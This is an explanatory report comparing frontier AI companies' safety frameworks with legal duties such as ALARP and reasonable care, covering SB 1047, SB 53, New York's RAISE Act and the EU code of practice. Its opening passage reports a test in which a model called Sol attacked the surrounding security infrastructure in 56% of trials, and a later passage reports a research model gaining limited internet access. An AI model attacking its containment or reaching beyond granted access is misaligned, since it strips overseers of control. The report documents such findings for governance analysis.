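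The evidence for the safeguards was harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of trials and Astra never did. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and limits on access, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse does not measure the remaining risk. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, or how much risk remained with all the safeguards in place.

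### Whether OpenAI kept to its rule

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt all of it. It could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun on 7 August, when the Critical level was only a possibility. Yet OpenAI had written in its Frontier Governance Framework that, as a precaution, it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. On that approach, the duty to halt applied to Astra from the first warning.

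OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate Critical standard before it resumed the large run or released the model. In *Path to Astra*, it said its safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It described what it had done about both, but outsiders had no standard to compare those measures with.

The rule requires OpenAI to have "specified" the safeguards, and an unpublished internal standard might satisfy it. OpenAI said it restarted the large run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so it may have complied with the wording on standards, though nobody outside the company could confirm this.

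In Version 2, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not published the update when it designated Astra, and it still does not appear to have done so. OpenAI was working on "a framework to codify these practices" on 28 September, and its *Safety* newsroom page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

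The threshold still led OpenAI to delay a valuable model, raise the security of its research environment and initially limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This is good evidence that a fixed threshold can make a company act, but weaker evidence that the threshold determines in advance how much action is enough.

### Safety cases as an aspiration

OpenAI's plans for future training runs would require more explanation than version 2 of its Preparedness Framework does. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear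 power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines include some strong internal checks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

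The dissenting report could bring OpenAI closer to ALARP in practice, because a critic could point out a safeguard that the team had left out, and the team would have to explain why. Still, responding to a critic is a lighter burden than ALARP places on a company.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It had also again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

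### Google DeepMind and proportionality

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also begins with what a model can do. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a five-step process that starts with identifying risks and ends with deciding whether to accept them. Google DeepMind bases that decision on a set of factors that can make residual risk acceptable, so the process has an end point.

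Google DeepMind describes proportionality as "central" to its framework. The principle can support an open-ended duty to reduce risk, as it does in Britain, but Google DeepMind also uses it to limit what it recommends. It sets some of its recommended security levels for preventing model theft lower than it otherwise would because of "costs to innovation".

Tight security can slow research and make collaboration harder, but under ALARP these drawbacks would excuse a company from adopting it only if they were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

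In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations for all developers.

In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote of risks "minimised to an acceptable level", and in 2026 it wrote of risks "reduced". This change does not by itself show that the company weakened its policy. "Minimised" is the stronger verb, but the 2025 phrase already allowed the company to stop at an acceptable level, so it did not commit Google DeepMind to reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

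In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which applied the previous version of the framework, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level. The framework requires a safety case before general release only when a model has reached one of these thresholds, so Gemini 3 Pro did not need a safety case.

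## California's SB 1047 and the rules companies have backed since

In 2024 California nearly enacted a duty to reduce AI risk. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February, and its final version would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Letters that several AI companies wrote about the bill show how they react when a court, rather than the company, would decide how much safety is enough.

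### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its requirements for developers changed twice.

| Version | Main test for the developer |
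|---|---|
| March 2024 | Before training, decide whether it can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities. If it cannot, adopt safeguards, and do not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk remains |
| June 2024 | Adopt a safety protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" that its models will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

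The March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, worked much like a capability threshold. A developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities was exempt from most of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model before training it. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol.

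The August wording replaced "reasonable assurance", which concerns the result, with "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. Tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024, so a developer could have taken every sensible precaution and still been unable to assure anyone that its model was safe. Such a developer would have met its duty under the August wording.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined a limit with a duty, as British regulation does. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" and re-evaluate them every year, and neither rule included a number.

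The bill also limited developers' ability to argue that their models added little risk beyond what already existed. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but not if the only other sources were covered models. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's covered model would have given the same one.

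### How reasonable care differs from ALARP

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court asks what a reasonably careful person or company would have done in the same circumstances. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

American lawyers often explain the standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 appeal. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under this cost-benefit test, a careful company in the invented example would buy the extra safeguard for $10 million but not for $50 million, though ALARP could still require it at the higher price.

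Juries seldom do this sum, and the bill did not ask them to. It listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could have fully followed its own protocol, matched its competitors and still lost in court. This is the biggest difference from the companies' own frameworks, which let each company decide what is sufficient.

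It is less clear whether the duty was open-ended, but it seems to have been, because whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends partly on how easily someone could reduce it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster might be reasonable if no affordable measure would lower it, and unreasonable if a $10 million safeguard would remove nine-tenths of it. The duty would still have been weaker than ALARP, since a company could refuse a safeguard that cost somewhat more than it was worth, and the state would normally have had to prove that the company was careless. "Unreasonable risk" also sounds like a threshold below which a developer could stop, and because of the veto, no court ever interpreted the wording.

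The Attorney General could have sought penalties only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, would not have required harm. Developers would also have needed an annual independent audit from 2026. They would have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement that included the risk that their protocol might not be enough, in effect a statement of residual risk.

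### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, while the bill still required reasonable assurance, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It objected most strongly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that the state could sue a company for large penalties because its safety protocol fell short of a standard, when nobody yet knew which practices worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic also argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

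Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety protocol but decide its contents themselves. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If weaknesses in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

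Anthropic accepted that developers have a duty to reduce risk. It argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so the developer should investigate potentially catastrophic uses and "take reasonable measures to prevent such uses". Anthropic did not specify a level of risk at which this duty would end. It also asked for a clause that made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care", and the final bill included one.

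Anthropic resisted letting the state enforce the duty in advance. It saw one advantage of its approach as letting sceptics "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. But the public would share that peril, and liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the company in the invented example could pay at most $20 billion of the $200 billion in damage. The safeguard would then save the company an expected $1.8 million a year, compared with $18 million for everyone affected, so the company would refuse to spend $10 million on it. An audit or an injunction before the disaster could correct this. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

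The August amendments gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. The letter counted a clearer standard of care among the main benefits (Anthropic, 2024). The bill established that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and tied their liability to the quality of their protocols, which gave them a reason to write protocols that worked. Anthropic wanted that incentive to apply "across the industry". It also had a commercial interest in this, since a company that already spends heavily on safety is better off if its competitors have to do the same.

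Anthropic still worried that auditors, following rules set by a state agency, would check for "reasonable care" before any harm had occurred, and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions too freely. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint. It also thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark was August 2026.

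### What OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It thought states should concentrate on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

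Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for national security risks, but it didn't object to the duty of reasonable care. Its argument would have applied equally to a state law with a fixed threshold, and a federal law imposing the same duty of care would have resolved most of its objections.

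Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This complaint is about the burden on business, and a company could make it about any strict rule.

Meta's objections addressed the duty more directly. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta criticised the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". It said there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill envisaged. This was a good criticism at the time, when developers still had to give reasonable assurance. It has less force against a duty of reasonable care, because a court can ask what a careful company would do when the tests are poor.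 The company would find it harder to predict the court's answer, though, and such vagueness is a drawback of any open-ended duty. Missing benchmarks are at least as serious a problem for a fixed threshold, which is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

Meta also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". It releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, so it cannot monitor how people use them or take them back. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would be less likely to release such models openly for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them. Meta was objecting to the scope of liability, but an open-ended duty could also conflict with its strategy, which depended on open release. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the reasonable precaution might be not to release it openly at all.

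Business groups made broader claims. On 6 September, after the legislature had adopted the reasonable care standard, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still accused the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability". That standard does not require guarantees, and a company breaches it only by being careless. The Chamber had a slightly better case against the bill's separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the ban did not mention carelessness.

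None of the letters from Anthropic and OpenAI mentions ALARP, the British standard. The companies were responding to an American standard of care, so the omission is not evidence that they would reject ALARP.

### Wiener's answer and the veto

In May 2024, Senator Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* told developers that they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risk, but would not have to eliminate it. After the August amendments, he could add that existing law already required everyone to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* made the same point, calling reasonable care "the default standard in common law".

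This was a strong answer to anyone alarmed by the standard itself, but it did not fully describe the bill. The bill would also have added audits, allowed the state to act before anyone was hurt, and removed doubt about whether developers were responsible for misuse by strangers. Anthropic welcomed that last change.

Some opponents misdescribed the bill. More than 130 startup founders warned, in a letter circulated by the startup investor Y Combinator, that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. The version they were criticizing made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, but did not make it a crime to overlook a risk. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, later listed the claim about jail among several misrepresentations of the bill.

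Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September for a different reason. The bill selected models by their size and cost, and Newsom (2024) argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

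Newsom's veto ended the best chance of an explicit duty of care for frontier developers, but he did not discuss the standard of care and gave no sign that he thought the duty too demanding. He also did not accept OpenAI's view that such risks were a purely federal matter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, instead requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, said it is based on companies "defining their own safety protocols" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill codifies "voluntary commitments".

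Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had urged him to let AI companies comply only with federal standards, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain its thresholds and safeguards but does not say how strict they must be. The company in the invented example could refuse the $10 million safeguard unless its own framework promised it. Late amendments also weakened the law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of models used internally out of public view.

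The two bills also give companies different incentives when they write their protocols. Under SB 1047, a better protocol would have helped a company show that it had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, a company can be penalised for breaking any promise it makes, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. Public pressure may encourage companies to promise more, because everyone can read and compare their frameworks.

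New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar direction. The version legislators passed in June 2025, much like SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill with rules close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law while continuing to call for federal legislation.

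The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories define their own risk tiers, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

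The company still sets this limit itself, but the code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. That standard rises as the field improves, whatever the company wrote the year before, so it is a little like the recognised good practice that British inspectors use. The code does not require a company with acceptable risk to adopt every further safeguard that is worth its cost.

### Proposals for federal law and shared limits

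Anthropic has since written its own bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had asked for nearly the same restriction in July 2024, when it wanted most government action before harm occurred to be limited to imminent catastrophic risks. Because the test concerns how dangerous the model is, the government could not stop a company merely for leaving out a cheap and useful safeguard.

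Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

OpenAI's latest proposal is for the whole industry to agree on capability thresholds. On 30 November, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit, and the limits would move over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

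Shared limits would address the collective action problem that led Anthropic to abandon its unilateral promise, because no company would have to stop alone. They would also make companies justify their safeguards repeatedly as models improved. But a company would have to do this only when it wanted to pass a limit, and "adequate", like "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's own framework, doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough.

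OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.
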